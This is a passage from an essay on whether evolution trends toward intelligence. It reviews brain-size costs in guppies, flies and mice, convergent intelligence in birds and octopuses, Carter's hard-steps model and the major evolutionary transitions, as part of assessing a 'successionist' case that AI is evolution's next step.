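We can put these figures into the inequality above. If the risk of death in the streams had stayed constant, a large-brained female would live about 20% longer than a small-brained one, so *b* is 0.20. With *c* at 0.19, the result is 1.20 × 0.81, or about 0.97, which means selection would slightly favour the smaller brain. The figures come from different generations living in different conditions, so the second decimal place is unreliable. Still, a result this close to 1 suggests that large brains could spread through a population if there were a few more predators and disappear if there were a few fewer.

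In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, Aiello welcomed the first guppy results but was wary of extending them to other species, and wanted to see the same done with mammals such as mice. The closest experiment so far is a Polish one that bred mice for high or low energy use at rest. Goncerzewicz, Górkiewicz and colleagues (2022), in *Brain size, gut size and cognitive abilities*, found that the high-energy mice learned faster both to find sugar water and to avoid a bitter drink. They had larger guts than the low-energy mice, but not larger brains. The connections between their nerve cells strengthened more readily with use, which is probably why they learned faster. There was only one high-energy line and one low-energy line, so chance differences are harder to rule out than with the guppies. Still, the experiment is a reason not to infer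 intelligence directly from brain size, and it suggests that better learning can require more energy without requiring a larger brain.

### Breeding cleverer flies

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies for their ability to learn. They offered the flies two jellies to lay eggs on, one orange and one pineapple, and made one of them bitter with quinine. Later they offered both jellies without the quinine, and bred the next generation only from eggs laid on the jelly that had not been bitter. Flies that remembered which jelly had been bitter therefore had more descendants. Within 15 generations, the flies learned noticeably better than unselected ones.

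In 2003 Mery and Kawecki reported that, when food was scarce, larvae from the better-learning lines did worse in competition with larvae of another strain than unselected larvae did. The selection had acted on adults' memory, but it made the larvae poorer competitors whether or not they had anything to learn.

Adult flies bred to learn better were also at a disadvantage. In later work with the same kind of selection, their lives were about 15% shorter than those of unselected flies. Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, then tested the reverse, using flies that other researchers had bred for long life. Early in life, these flies learned almost 40% less well than normal.

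The flies evolved better learning within fifteen generations, which is too short a time for many useful new mutations to arise, so the gene variants for better learning were probably already in the population. Natural selection could have made them common earlier but hadn't, presumably because flies that learned better didn't leave more offspring.

Not every experiment finds that fast learning has large drawbacks. *What are the costs of learning?* describes parasitic wasps that researchers bred to learn faster. These wasps lived as long, stored as much fat and laid as many eggs as other wasps. But when the researchers stopped selecting for fast learning, the wasps' descendants slowly went back to learning at the old rate, which suggests that fast learning had some small drawback that the researchers didn't detect.

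### Where cleverness pays

The best evidence for the benefits of intelligence comes from animals in unfamiliar places. In 2005 the ecologist Daniel Sol and his colleagues examined records of more than 600 attempts to introduce birds to new regions. Species with larger brains for their size were more likely to establish themselves, apparently because they more often invented new ways of feeding. Sol later found the same pattern in introduced mammals, and also that larger-brained birds have lower death rates in the wild. Kotrschal and colleagues note that the pattern also holds for introduced reptiles, but not for introduced fish.

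Sol calls the general idea the *cognitive buffer hypothesis*. An animal that can change its behaviour has some protection when conditions change, so variable places should favour larger brains. Sayol, Maspons and colleagues tested this on more than 1,200 bird species in *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds* (2016), using satellite data on how much plant growth varies over time. Species that live with more variation tend to have larger brains. Their reconstructions are consistent with brains growing after the birds moved into variable places, though birds with large brains may also have been better at colonising them.

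Grouse stay through harsh northern winters despite having small brains, as *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* points out. Several species spend the winter eating conifer needles or buds, which are easy to find but hard to digest, so a long gut is more useful to them than a good memory. A crow can live through the same winter in the same forest by finding scarce food instead.

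Quick learning can even be harmful. *The quick are the dead* reports on pheasants that researchers tested and then released into the wild. Those that were slow to drop a learned association when it no longer brought a reward survived longer than those that were quick.

Primates have the largest brains for their size of any major group of mammals, and biologists have argued for decades about why. The *social brain hypothesis*, which the anthropologist Robin Dunbar made famous, holds that living in a group requires an animal to keep track of relatives, allies and rivals. Primates in larger groups do tend to have a larger neocortex. The main alternative explanation is ecological. Leaves are everywhere, but ripe fruit is scattered and lasts only a few days, so a monkey that eats fruit has to remember where the trees are and when to visit them.

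In 2017 Alex DeCasien and two colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size, while group size did not. Fruit-eaters had about 25% more brain tissue than leaf-eaters of the same body weight. In the same year Lauren Powell and two colleagues showed that the result can depend on which set of brain measurements researchers use. *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants* describes the debate as still open. Even a firm link between fruit and brain size would be ambiguous. Fruit might favour large brains because foraging for it is a harder problem than foraging for leaves, or it might just make large brains easier to sustain because it supplies more usable energy.

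The social explanation is more useful to a successionist, because clever rivals could set off an arms race of the kind Dawkins described. That may be why brains grew so consistently in primates. But such a race can happen only among animals that recognise one another and gain by outwitting or helping particular individuals. Wildebeest live in herds of many thousands and show no sign of one.

### When the benefit disappears

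If learning stops being useful, selection can quickly reduce the ability to learn. Male fruit flies normally fight one another and chase several females. Hollis and Kawecki removed this competition by giving each male a single mate. After a few dozen generations, the males had become worse at learning, The New York Times (2014) reported.

The sea squirt goes through something similar within one lifetime. Its larva looks like a tadpole and has a small brain with fewer than 200 nerve cells, including sensors for light and gravity, which it uses to find a place to live. It then glues itself to a rock head first, absorbs its tail and breaks down much of its nervous system. It also builds a new nerve centre to run its adult body, so the popular claim that it eats its brain is only half true. The adult stays in place and filters food from seawater, so it doesn't need to steer. These changes are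 part of each sea squirt's development rather than evolution, but selection must have favoured the programme that produces them. Sea squirts and their kin are the closest living relatives of vertebrates, so belonging to our branch of the animal family doesn't guarantee a growing brain.

### Brains and extinction

A trait can help individuals and still make a species more likely to die out. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues compared the brain sizes of their 474 mammal species with each species' status on the Red List, the standard international ranking of extinction risk. Across mammals, larger brains had no direct effect on the risk. They raised it indirectly, because larger brains go with longer pregnancies and later weaning, which go with greater risk. A species that breeds slowly can't replace its losses when people hunt it. Among primates, larger brains were linked to higher risk even after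 the team had allowed for slow breeding.

The sample contains too few rodents and bats, the two largest orders of mammals, and it covers only a world full of people, so the past may have been different. The ecologist Eric Abelson found that over the past 40 million years, carnivore species with larger brains were less likely to die out, except among the very largest species. Abelson suggests in UT Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores* that humans have since changed what it takes to survive.

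That explanation is incomplete. Dembitzer and colleagues found that large brains helped mammals survive the extinctions around the end of the last ice age, and humans probably caused many of those too. Perhaps wariness was enough to survive spears but not guns and bulldozers. Large brains have been an advantage in some periods and a disadvantage in others.

### Success without brains

If intelligence were generally the best way to succeed, one might expect intelligent organisms to dominate the planet. In 2018 Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated how much carbon each kind of living thing contains, which is a convenient way to compare their total mass without counting water:

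| Group | Carbon (billion tonnes) | Share of all life |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 450 | 82% |
| Bacteria | 70 | 13% |
| All animals | 2 | 0.4% |
| Humans | 0.06 | 0.01% |

Plants outweigh humans by about 7,500 to one, and bacteria outweigh us by more than 1,000 to one. About 70% of plant mass is the wood of trees, according to *The Woody Planet*, and much of that wood is dead tissue. The figure for bacteria is very uncertain because many live deep underground. But even if both ratios were a tenth as large, plants and bacteria would each still outweigh humans more than a hundredfold.

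But biomass is in some ways an unfair measure of success. Each level of a food chain receives only about a tenth of the energy of the level below, so animals could never weigh as much as plants, however intelligent they were. Humans do extremely well compared with other mammals. By the same estimates, we weigh about eight times as much as all wild mammals, and our livestock weigh more than we do. We do even better on other measures. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* multiplies the mass of each kind of organism by the distance it travels in a year. On that measure, cars alone move about as much as all life on Earth. Humans are also the only species that has been to the Moon or could deflect an asteroid.

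The reply is a good one for humans, but not for intelligent animals in general. Every great ape species except ours is endangered, and rats and mice vastly outnumber them all. The reply doesn't cover most of human history either. Just before the invention of farming, about 12,000 years ago, there were probably only a few million people in the world, although their brains were at least as large as ours.

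Hominin brains grew over some two million years because slightly larger brains helped individuals raise more children at the time. Natural selection could not have favoured larger brains for benefits that came much later, such as farming and rockets.

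## Would human-level intelligence evolve again?

Natural selection favours better brains only in some circumstances, but human-level intelligence might still have been very likely to appear, because the Earth has had millions of animal species and only one of them had to evolve it. If we could rerun the history of life many times and this intelligence evolved nearly every time, successionists would have some reason to call it destined.

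Human-level intelligence here means the kind that lets a species build up technology over many generations. Astronomers who look for life elsewhere often ask whether a species could build a radio telescope, because they have some chance of detecting that kind of intelligence. Biologists can't rerun evolution, but they can count how often similar abilities have evolved in separate lineages. The date when humans appeared also provides some evidence, though less than one might expect.

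### Gould's tape and Conway Morris's convergences

In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, Gould imagined rewinding the history of life to the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago, and letting it run again like a tape. He thought that small early differences would lead to quite different animals, and that "the chance becomes vanishingly small that anything like human intelligence" would appear. His evidence came from the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil bed containing many animals that look like nothing alive today. He doubted that anyone watching at the time could have guessed which of them would leave descendants.

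Gould called this *contingency*, which can mean that an outcome was unlikely or that it depended on particular earlier events. Human intelligence certainly depended on earlier events, such as the evolution of animals with brains. Gould made the stronger claim that a rerun of evolution would probably lack both those events and any substitutes for them.

The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris did much of the research on the Burgess Shale that Gould relied on, but drew the opposite conclusion. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, argues that evolution has "surprisingly few choices", citing *convergence*, the independent evolution of similar traits in separate lineages. For example, poisonous frogs in Madagascar closely resemble the poison-arrow frogs of the American tropics. Flight evolved at least twice, and possibly four times, among the group of dinosaurs that includes the ancestors of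 birds. Some Triassic reptiles looked so much like later dinosaurs that palaeontologists mistook them for dinosaurs.

Simon Conway Morris called an earlier book on the subject *Life's Solution: Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe*. He thought something like a human was close to certain to evolve once life on Earth was well under way, although planets where life gets that far may be rare.

Conway Morris's examples are real, but they can't show how predictable evolution is as a whole, because nobody keeps an equally careful list of traits that evolved only once. Feathers and the elephant's trunk would be on that list. Biologists have to look at intelligence itself to find out which list human-level intelligence belongs on.

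### Replaying evolution with bacteria

Bacteria breed fast enough for biologists to carry out a small version of Gould's thought experiment. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from the same ancestor. Every day his laboratory moves some of each population into fresh liquid that contains a little glucose, and it regularly freezes samples it can later revive. The liquid also contains about twelve times as many citrate molecules as glucose molecules. *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present, so for years the citrate went unused.

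After about 31,500 generations, cells in one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to use citrate. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) explain how in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*. *E. coli* already has a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene is inactive when oxygen is present. A copying error duplicated a stretch of DNA and put a second copy of the gene next to a switch that works in oxygen. The first cells with this mutation could use only a little of the citrate. Further mutations let their descendants use all of it, and by about 33,000 generations those descendants dominated the population. Thirty years into the experiment, none of the other eleven populations had evolved this ability.

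The copying error might have been very rare but possible at any time, or earlier mutations might have made the ability easier to evolve. Zachary Blount and his colleagues tested this by thawing cells from different points in the population's history and letting them evolve again. The ability reappeared only rarely. It never reappeared in cells from before generation 20,000, and it reappeared more often in cells from shortly before it first evolved, so the population's history did matter.

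To find out why, Leon and colleagues inserted the key mutation into the original ancestor and 23 later strains, then made each strain compete with a matching strain that lacked it. In the ancestor, the mutation gave an advantage of about 1%, close to the smallest difference they could detect. In the cells where it eventually succeeded, the advantage was a little over 2%. But it was harmful in 11 of the 23 other strains, cutting fitness by more than 20% in five of them. Adaptation to glucose had temporarily blocked the evolution of citrate use, until later mutations made it possible again. Early in the experiment, the mutation also faced competition from many others that brought larger benefits, so a cell with a 1% advantage would probably have lost out before its descendants could improve on it.

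Conway Morris accepts that the result is "genuine, but of only parochial relevance". He points out that most other microbes can use citrate, and that *E. coli* in the wild sometimes acquires the ability from loops of DNA that pass between bacteria. In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen and two colleagues strengthened his case by showing that an innovation that is very rare in one environment can be routine in another. They gave *E. coli* citrate with little or nothing else to eat and obtained 46 separate citrate-using strains, and the first step took as few as 12 generations.

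This is a good answer about citrate, because many other microbes could have used the citrate if *E. coli* had never evolved the ability. It doesn't apply to human-level intelligence, since no other living species has that.

### Crows, parrots and octopuses

Intelligence below the human level has evolved several times. New Caledonian crows make hooks out of twigs and use them to pull grubs from holes. Wild Goffin's cockatoos in Indonesia make up to three kinds of wooden tool to open a single fruit. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived more than 300 million years ago and had a very small brain, so large brains evolved separately in the two groups. Birds' neurons are also packed more tightly than mammals'. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues reported that a blue-and-yellow macaw's brain weighs about a quarter as much as a rhesus macaque's, yet has slightly more neurons in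 the part that corresponds to the cerebral cortex.

Birds and mammals might still have enlarged a circuit they both inherited. The mammalian neocortex has six layers of cells. Birds have clusters of cells in place of most of those layers, and neuroscientists have argued since the 1960s about whether the clusters and layers are two arrangements of the same ancestral circuit.

Three papers in *Science* in February 2025 compared the brain cells of birds and mammals. Fernando García-Moreno's group followed developing neurons in chicks, geckos and mice. Birds and mammals ended up with similar sensory circuits, but the neurons formed in different places, at different times and with different genes active, so the group concluded that the circuits had evolved independently. Henrik Kaessmann's group found that inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, have changed little since the common ancestor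 of birds and mammals, whereas many excitatory neurons, which activate others, have changed a great deal. Stein Aerts's group compared the stretches of DNA that switch genes on and found that some excitatory neurons in chickens still resemble neurons in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex. Together, these results suggest that birds and mammals evolved similar circuits separately, using some cell types that both had inherited.

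Octopuses are far more distant relatives, whose last common ancestor with humans lived around 600 million years ago and probably resembled a tiny worm. A common octopus has about 500 million neurons, roughly two thirds of them in its arms. It can learn to open jars, and some octopuses carry coconut shells around to hide in. But most live for only a year or two and never meet their parents, so an octopus can't pass on what it has discovered.

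Flexible problem-solving has therefore evolved at least three times. If "anything like human intelligence" includes a crow's, Gould was probably wrong.

### How independent are the repeats?

The astrobiologist Charles Lineweaver (2007, *Paleontological Tests*) thinks these cases are less independent than they look, because separate lineages inherited most of their machinery from the same ancestors. The animals that evolved eyes, a common example of convergence, shared ancestors for about 3.5 billion years and diverged about 500 million years ago. By then they already had the same light-sensitive proteins and the same ways of controlling genes. In Lineweaver's phrase, they were "working in the same workshop, with the same tools". Dolphins and humans have been separate for only about 85 million years, and their common ancestor already had a head and a small brain.

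Lineweaver also thinks people choose to track intelligence because humans have the most of it. A graph of nose length over the past 200 million years that ended with elephants would show a similar rise, but people wouldn't consider that rise a law of nature.

His arithmetic overstates how much the lineages shared. For most of those 3.5 billion years, our ancestors were single cells with no brain to pass on. Octopuses and humans inherited nerve cells and the chemistry that makes them work, but nothing like a large brain. Octopuses are therefore much better evidence than dolphins that evolution can produce intelligence by more than one route.

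How much Lineweaver's objection matters also depends on where the rerun starts. If humans died out tomorrow, other animals would still have their inherited brains, which would make a new intelligent species on Earth more likely. On a planet where life began separately, nerve cells might never evolve. Gould's rerun falls between these cases, because it starts when animals already had nerve cells.

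The philosopher Russell Powell takes a middle position in his 2020 book *Contingency and Convergence*. He argues that biologists should give less weight to a repeated trait when the lineages inherited the specific machinery that made it easy to evolve. Even by this standard, he thinks basic minds are a repeatable outcome. Vertebrates, arthropods and the group that includes octopuses separately evolved actively moving bodies, image-forming eyes and brains that use the images to guide action. He is much more doubtful about technological civilisation, which needed an unusual combination of abilities and has not arisen repeatedly in the same way.

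### One technological species

The astronomer Carl Sagan and the biologist Ernst Mayr debated that last step in 1995. Sagan said that "it is better to be smart than to be stupid" and that the fossil record shows a trend towards intelligence. Mayr replied that bacteria, fungi and plants should then have become intelligent. Sagan answered that bacteria *had* become intelligent, because some of them were our ancestors. Lineweaver rightly rejects this answer, since the lineages that stayed bacteria have had about 3 billion years to become intelligent and have not.

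Sagan's better argument was that many evolutionary routes may lead to a species that can build a radio telescope. If there were 100 independent routes, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 63%. But nobody knows how many routes there are, and animals on Earth have completed only one.

Humans stand apart because of their *cumulative culture*, in which each generation improves on what it learned from the last, eventually producing tools that no individual could have invented alone. Some animals show traces of it. Homing pigeons, for example, find more efficient routes when experienced birds fly with new partners over several generations. But no other living species has accumulated enough inventions to control fire, let alone smelt metal. Neanderthals could do some of this, but they were close relatives who inherited much of their intelligence from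 the same ancestors as we did.

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) doubt that human uniqueness reveals much about how likely our intelligence was to evolve. They point out that other animals have many components of human intelligence, such as tool use and the ability to follow another's gaze. The first species to combine these components might also prevent others from doing so. Humans now occupy nearly every habitat on land, and they may have helped to wipe out the Neanderthals.

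This could explain why humans have no rivals today, but not why nothing like us appeared earlier. Mills and colleagues use estimates that the air has contained enough oxygen for human-like animals for about 400 million years. They suggest that an industrial civilisation in the distant past might have left no evidence geologists would recognise. That is possible, but there is no sign of one. A long series of easy steps could also have taken 400 million years, so the delay doesn't prove that any single step was improbable.

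### Why our own existence tells us so little

We can't infer that intelligence is likely to evolve from the fact that it evolved on Earth, the only planet known to have life. Even if intelligence evolved on only one suitable planet in a billion, everyone able to ask the question would live on one of those planets, just as everyone in a survey of lottery winners would have won.

This is an *observation selection effect*, in which how people get evidence affects what they can find. It applies to everything that had to happen before people could exist. If cells with nuclei are necessary for intelligence, all intelligent observers will find such cells in their past, however unlikely the cells were to evolve. Observers will also find that every necessary step happened before their planet became uninhabitable.

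Humans' late appearance on Earth may indicate how long intelligence usually takes to evolve, as the physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983. Humans appeared when the Earth was about 4.5 billion years old, and many climate models predict that the brightening Sun will make it unsuitable for complex life in about another billion years. Carter assumed that the time intelligence usually takes to evolve has little to do with how long a star keeps a planet habitable, so the two are unlikely to be similar. If intelligence usually took far less time, it should have appeared here much earlier. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer, so most planets never produce it and the few that do tend to produce it late.

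### Counting hard steps

A *hard step* is an evolutionary event so improbable that its expected waiting time exceeds the time a planet stays habitable. Suppose a planet is habitable for a time *T*, and intelligence requires *n* hard steps in a fixed order. The chance of completing one hard step is roughly proportional to the time available, so doubling the time doubles the chance. With two steps, doubling the time makes the chance four times as high. In general, the chance of finishing all the steps by time *t* is proportional to *t* multiplied by itself *n* times. Among the rare planets that finish before *T*, the share that have finished by an earlier time *t* is therefore:

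$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^n$$

The average finishing time on these planets follows from this:

$$\bar{t} = \int_0^T t \cdot \frac{n\,t^{n-1}}{T^n}\,dt = \frac{n}{n+1}\,T$$

So the expected time left is:

$$T - \bar{t} = \frac{T}{n+1}$$

The same answer follows from treating the times of the hard steps on a successful planet as *n* points scattered at random along a line. The points divide the line into *n* + 1 gaps with the same average length, and the last gap is the time left.

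If *T* is 5.5 billion years and 1 billion years remain, *n* + 1 is 5.5, so *n* is about 4 or 5. Carter originally thought the Earth would stay habitable for about another 5 billion years, which suggested only one or two hard steps. He raised his estimate in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) because climate models had since lowered the estimated time left to about a billion years.

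Newer models, however, give land plants a longer future. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham, Halevy and Abbot, 2024) estimates that they could last up to 1.86 billion more years, which reduces *n* to about 2.4. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) reaches a similar upper limit with a more detailed climate model. Both results depend on how quickly rocks will remove carbon dioxide from the air as the Earth warms, so a figure nearer 1 billion years is still possible.

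Even if the time left were certain, one planet would not be enough to estimate *n* very precisely. With just one hard step and a window of 5.5 billion years, about 18% of the planets that produce intelligence would do so in the last billion years of the window.

The number of hard steps also doesn't show how hard they were. If intelligence needed two steps, with average waiting times of 50 billion and 500 billion years, only about one planet in 1,700 would complete both within 5.5 billion years. On those that did, the first step would happen at about 1.8 billion years on average and the second at about 3.7 billion, even though one is ten times harder than the other. Making both steps a million times harder would leave these times almost unchanged. As Graham and colleagues note, even one hard step could make intelligent life extremely rare.

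The model also predicts that hard steps will be spread fairly evenly through a planet's history, as they roughly are in Earth's. Mills and colleagues listed the five steps that scientists have proposed most often: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with nuclei, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Carter's own list had six, including the origin of sex. The five steps lie about 0.84 billion years apart on average, and the longest gap is only two to three times the shortest. This supports the model only weakly, because scientists already knew the rough dates when they chose the steps.

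### Putting odds on intelligence

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, turned Carter's argument into a calculation of probabilities. They assumed that intelligence needed four steps: the origin of life, cells with nuclei, sex, and intelligence itself. Because nobody knows how improbable these steps are, they began by allowing each an average waiting time anywhere from about five minutes to ten billion billion years, treating every tenfold range within that span as equally likely. They then revised these probabilities using the dates of the four steps, and corrected for the fact that observers can exist only where all four succeeded.

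The results for one set of dates show how much the evidence changed:

| Chance that intelligence evolves while a planet like Earth is habitable | Probability before using the dates | Probability after using the dates |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100 | 18% | 0.03% |
| More than 1 in a trillion | 39% | 1.4% |
| More than 1 in a trillion trillion | 71% | 11% |

The dates mostly rule out fast steps. If all four steps usually took a few million years, intelligence would have appeared long ago. But the dates can't distinguish a step that takes a trillion years on average from one that takes a trillion trillion, so the belief that intelligence is astronomically rare comes partly from the starting assumptions. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this. In a model with three steps, they would have to rule out average waiting times above about 40 billion years to get even a 10% probability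 that intelligence had more than a 10% chance of evolving. They consider such a limit unrealistic, given how little is known about the way these steps happened.

They also list evidence that would change their minds. A second, unrelated origin of life would show that life starts fairly easily, just as more than 40 separate origins of many-celled organisms show that this step is not astronomically rare. Proof that life began within about 5 million years of the Earth becoming habitable would have a similar effect.

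A philosophical argument could also overturn the result. Under the *self-indication assumption*, people should give more weight to theories that predict more observers, because people are more likely to exist if such a theory is true. This strongly favours theories in which intelligence evolves easily. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues leave the assumption out of their main calculation and warn that it would also favour any bizarre theory that predicted enough observers. But they accept that it would undermine their result, and they don't try to settle whether it is sound. The table therefore depends on an open question about how to reason from one's own existence.

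If Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are right, intelligence was not destined when life began. But we can't tell from the dates which steps were hard. Cells with nuclei might have been the difficult step, and intelligence might have evolved easily once there were animals. Conway Morris could therefore accept much of their calculation. It supports the idea of a "lonely universe" in his title, but doesn't settle whether humans were inevitable once life on Earth had passed the early steps.

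Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, suggest that one of the hard steps did come late. They single out the origins of the genetic code and of symbolic language, because a code is useless without something to interpret it, and the interpreter depends on the code. A word, for example, is useless until someone else understands it. The difficulty of evolving language could explain why crows and octopuses solve problems but don't build radio telescopes. The proposal is still a conjecture, supported by a mathematical model of signalling rather than by evidence about how often language evolves.

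### Did the environment set the pace?

Mills and colleagues propose that none of the steps was hard. They argue that an essential event may look unique because other lineages that did the same thing died out without leaving recognisable fossils. They draw on Vermeij, who found that innovations biologists consider unique tend to be much older than those known to have evolved repeatedly, as we would expect if evidence of the repeats disappears over time.

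An amoeba called *Paulinella* shows how this could happen. About 100 million years ago, it turned a free-living photosynthetic bacterium into a permanent part of its cells, much as the ancestor of algae and plants had done earlier. Biologists long believed that this had happened only once. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with hundreds of thousands of species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know about it. The first lineage to succeed may also have prevented later ones from starting, by using up the resources they needed or changing the environment.

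Mills and colleagues attribute the late appearance of humans to oxygen levels. For about the first half of the Earth's history, the air had almost no oxygen. Cells with nuclei probably needed a little to evolve. People need more than half of today's level to live somewhere permanently, and an open fire needs nearly 90% of it. Oxygen has stayed that high for only about the last 400 million years. Humans had to wait for this, so their late arrival need not mean that their evolution was improbable.

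Mills and colleagues say they have proposed an alternative to the hard-steps model rather than disproved it, and they suggest ways to test the two. Biologists could look for evidence that supposedly unique steps happened more than once. Geologists could work out what conditions each step required and when the Earth first met them. Astronomers could study the atmospheres of Earth-like planets. If the origin of life is a hard step, signs of life should be rare. If there are no hard steps, signs of life should be common, as should oxygen on older planets and signs of technology on planets that are old enough.

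The economist Robin Hanson, who has developed Carter's model in several papers, replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?* He grants that each step might plausibly have happened only once the environment was right. But he thinks Mills and colleagues' account makes it a coincidence that the steps are fairly evenly spaced, and that the gaps between them are about as long as the time the Earth has left. He also asks why we see no alien civilisations if evolution produces them so readily. Mills and colleagues note that astronomers have searched only a tiny part of the sky in enough detail to find one.

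How closely the time left matches the gaps depends on the climate model. If plants have 1.8 billion years left, that is about twice the average gap of 0.84 billion years. This is still compatible with a model with five hard steps, in which about 19% of successful planets would have at least that long left, but the match is less impressive.

Carter considered the oxygen argument in 2007. He argued that living things produced the oxygen, so its rise might itself have been a hard step or the result of one. He also pointed out that a later start shortens the window but could still leave a hard step within it. On the figures from Mills and colleagues, the window for humans opened 400 million years ago and will close in a billion years, so we arrived 29% of the way through it. With a single hard step inside that window, 29% of successful planets would produce intelligence at least that early. The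 timing therefore doesn't rule out a hard step, even if oxygen explains most of the delay.

Mills and colleagues have greatly weakened the case for hard steps. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), which models how civilisations might spread through space, says that their criticism has reduced the impact of Hanson's theory of expanding aliens. But Mills and colleagues haven't shown that intelligence was likely. They don't know whether oxygen builds up on most planets with life, and they don't claim that *Homo sapiens* was inevitable.

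### A likely outcome is not a trend

If Mills and colleagues turn out to be right, and most old, Earth-like planets produce a species that can build radio telescopes, then intelligence was in that sense destined to appear on Earth. Successionists would still lack a reason to expect intelligence to keep increasing, which step 2 of their argument requires.

Gould's floor shows how a process can have a predictable result without any drive behind it. In the earlier toy example, 1,000 lineages move up and down at random above a minimum. After 10,000 steps, about 45 of them will be above 200, so it's almost certain that at least one will be, even though a lineage at 200 is as likely to move down next as up.

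Eyes, for example, have evolved perhaps 40 times, so they would probably evolve on any sunlit planet with animals. But eyes get sharper only until the benefits no longer justify the energy and space they need, and animals that evolve in dark caves lose them.

Rising oxygen made large, active animals possible and may have set the pace of their evolution. But oxygen has stayed near its present level for about 400 million years, so it no longer drives any advance. The conditions that allow complex life will also end when the Sun grows too bright. These conditions can explain why intelligent animals appeared when they did, but they give no reason to expect more intelligent ones to follow.

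## Do the major transitions in evolution lead to AI?

Evolution shows no general push towards greater complexity or larger brains, but some changes in the history of life do look like a series of steps. Genes that once copied themselves separately are now copied together on chromosomes. Cells whose ancestors lived alone make up the bodies of animals, and some animals live in colonies that reproduce as units. Biologists call such changes *major transitions*, and they are the strongest candidate for a direction in evolution. If AI is the next one, biology gives some support to step 3 of the successionist argument.

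### Two versions of the list

The idea became famous through *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, a 1995 book by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. They argued that some lineages became so complex because a few events changed how organisms store and pass on hereditary information. After many of these transitions, things that could previously reproduce on their own could reproduce only as parts of something larger.

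Twenty years later, Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, revised the list. The table compares his version with the original, as *Early evolution without a tree of life* gives it, and adds how often each transition is known to have happened:

| Transition | 1995 list | 2015 list | Known origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying molecules enclosed in compartments | Yes | Yes | 1 |
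| Chromosomes | Yes | Merged with the row above | 1 |
| The genetic code | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Cells with nuclei | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Sex | Yes | Merged with the row above | 1 |
| Plastids, which carry out photosynthesis in plants and algae | No | Yes | 2, plus later transfers between algae |
| Many-celled organisms | Yes | Yes | More than 20 |
| Animal colonies in which most members don't breed | Yes | Yes | At least a dozen |
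| Human societies with language | Yes | Yes | 1 |

Szathmáry also uses the biologist David Queller's distinction between *fraternal* and *egalitarian* transitions. The partners in a fraternal transition are relatives, like the cells of one body, and their kinship prevents most conflict between them. In an egalitarian transition they are unrelated, and the union lasts only if each gets a fair share of the reproduction. A union of humans and AI would be egalitarian.

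### How two cells became one

The origin of cells with nuclei is the best-known egalitarian transition. Animals, plants, fungi and amoebas all consist of such cells. The transition began with two microbes, a bacterium and an archaeon, which looks much like a bacterium but belongs to a different branch of life. Mills and colleagues note that the ancestors of both could live and reproduce alone.

The bacterium then came to live inside the archaeon, where its descendants became mitochondria, which supply most of the cell's usable energy. Biologists still argue about how it got in. The archaeon may have swallowed bacteria as food and failed to digest some of them. Or the two may have lived side by side, feeding on each other's waste, until one enclosed the other. Supporters of the second account say a cell could not have evolved the machinery for swallowing prey without the energy that mitochondria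 provide. Szathmáry is unconvinced, because some bacteria have about as many genes as some cells with nuclei. He admits the question looks more obscure than it did in 1995.

Sharing a cell creates a conflict, because the mitochondria that divide fastest leave the most descendants inside the cell, even if they do less for it. Most animals and plants inherit mitochondria from only one parent, usually the mother, which helps limit the spread of these fast-dividing types. Suppose one such type takes over every cell it enters and kills 10% of the offspring that carry it. If both parents passed on mitochondria, all of a couple's offspring would inherit the type when either partner had it. While it was rare, this would double its reach, and 90% of those offspring would survive, so it would become 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 times as common each generation. If only mothers pass on mitochondria, there is no doubling,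 so the type becomes 0.9 times as common each generation and dies out.

The cell also took control of the bacterium's genes, most of which disappeared or moved to the nucleus. Human mitochondria have 37 genes left, whereas free-living bacteria usually have thousands. The mitochondria now depend on more than a thousand proteins that the nucleus encodes. When the cell divides, each daughter cell receives some of the mitochondria. Neither partner can now reproduce without the other, so natural selection acts mainly on the whole cell.

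### Is the list a ladder?

Most lineages stopped early in the series of transitions, even though the transitions appear to lead from molecules to people when listed by date. Bacteria and archaea never acquired nuclei, and Szathmáry accepts that they still dominate the Earth. Many of the main branches of life with nuclei have remained single-celled. Many-celled organisms evolved more than 20 times, but Szathmáry thinks only plants, animals and fungi produced spectacular ones. About 2% of known insect species live in colonies with non-breeding workers, and humans are the only living species with language.

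Szathmáry suggests that biologists should start by assuming a random walk away from a minimum, the same floor that Gould described. The major transitions would then be the largest steps that a few lineages took away from that minimum.

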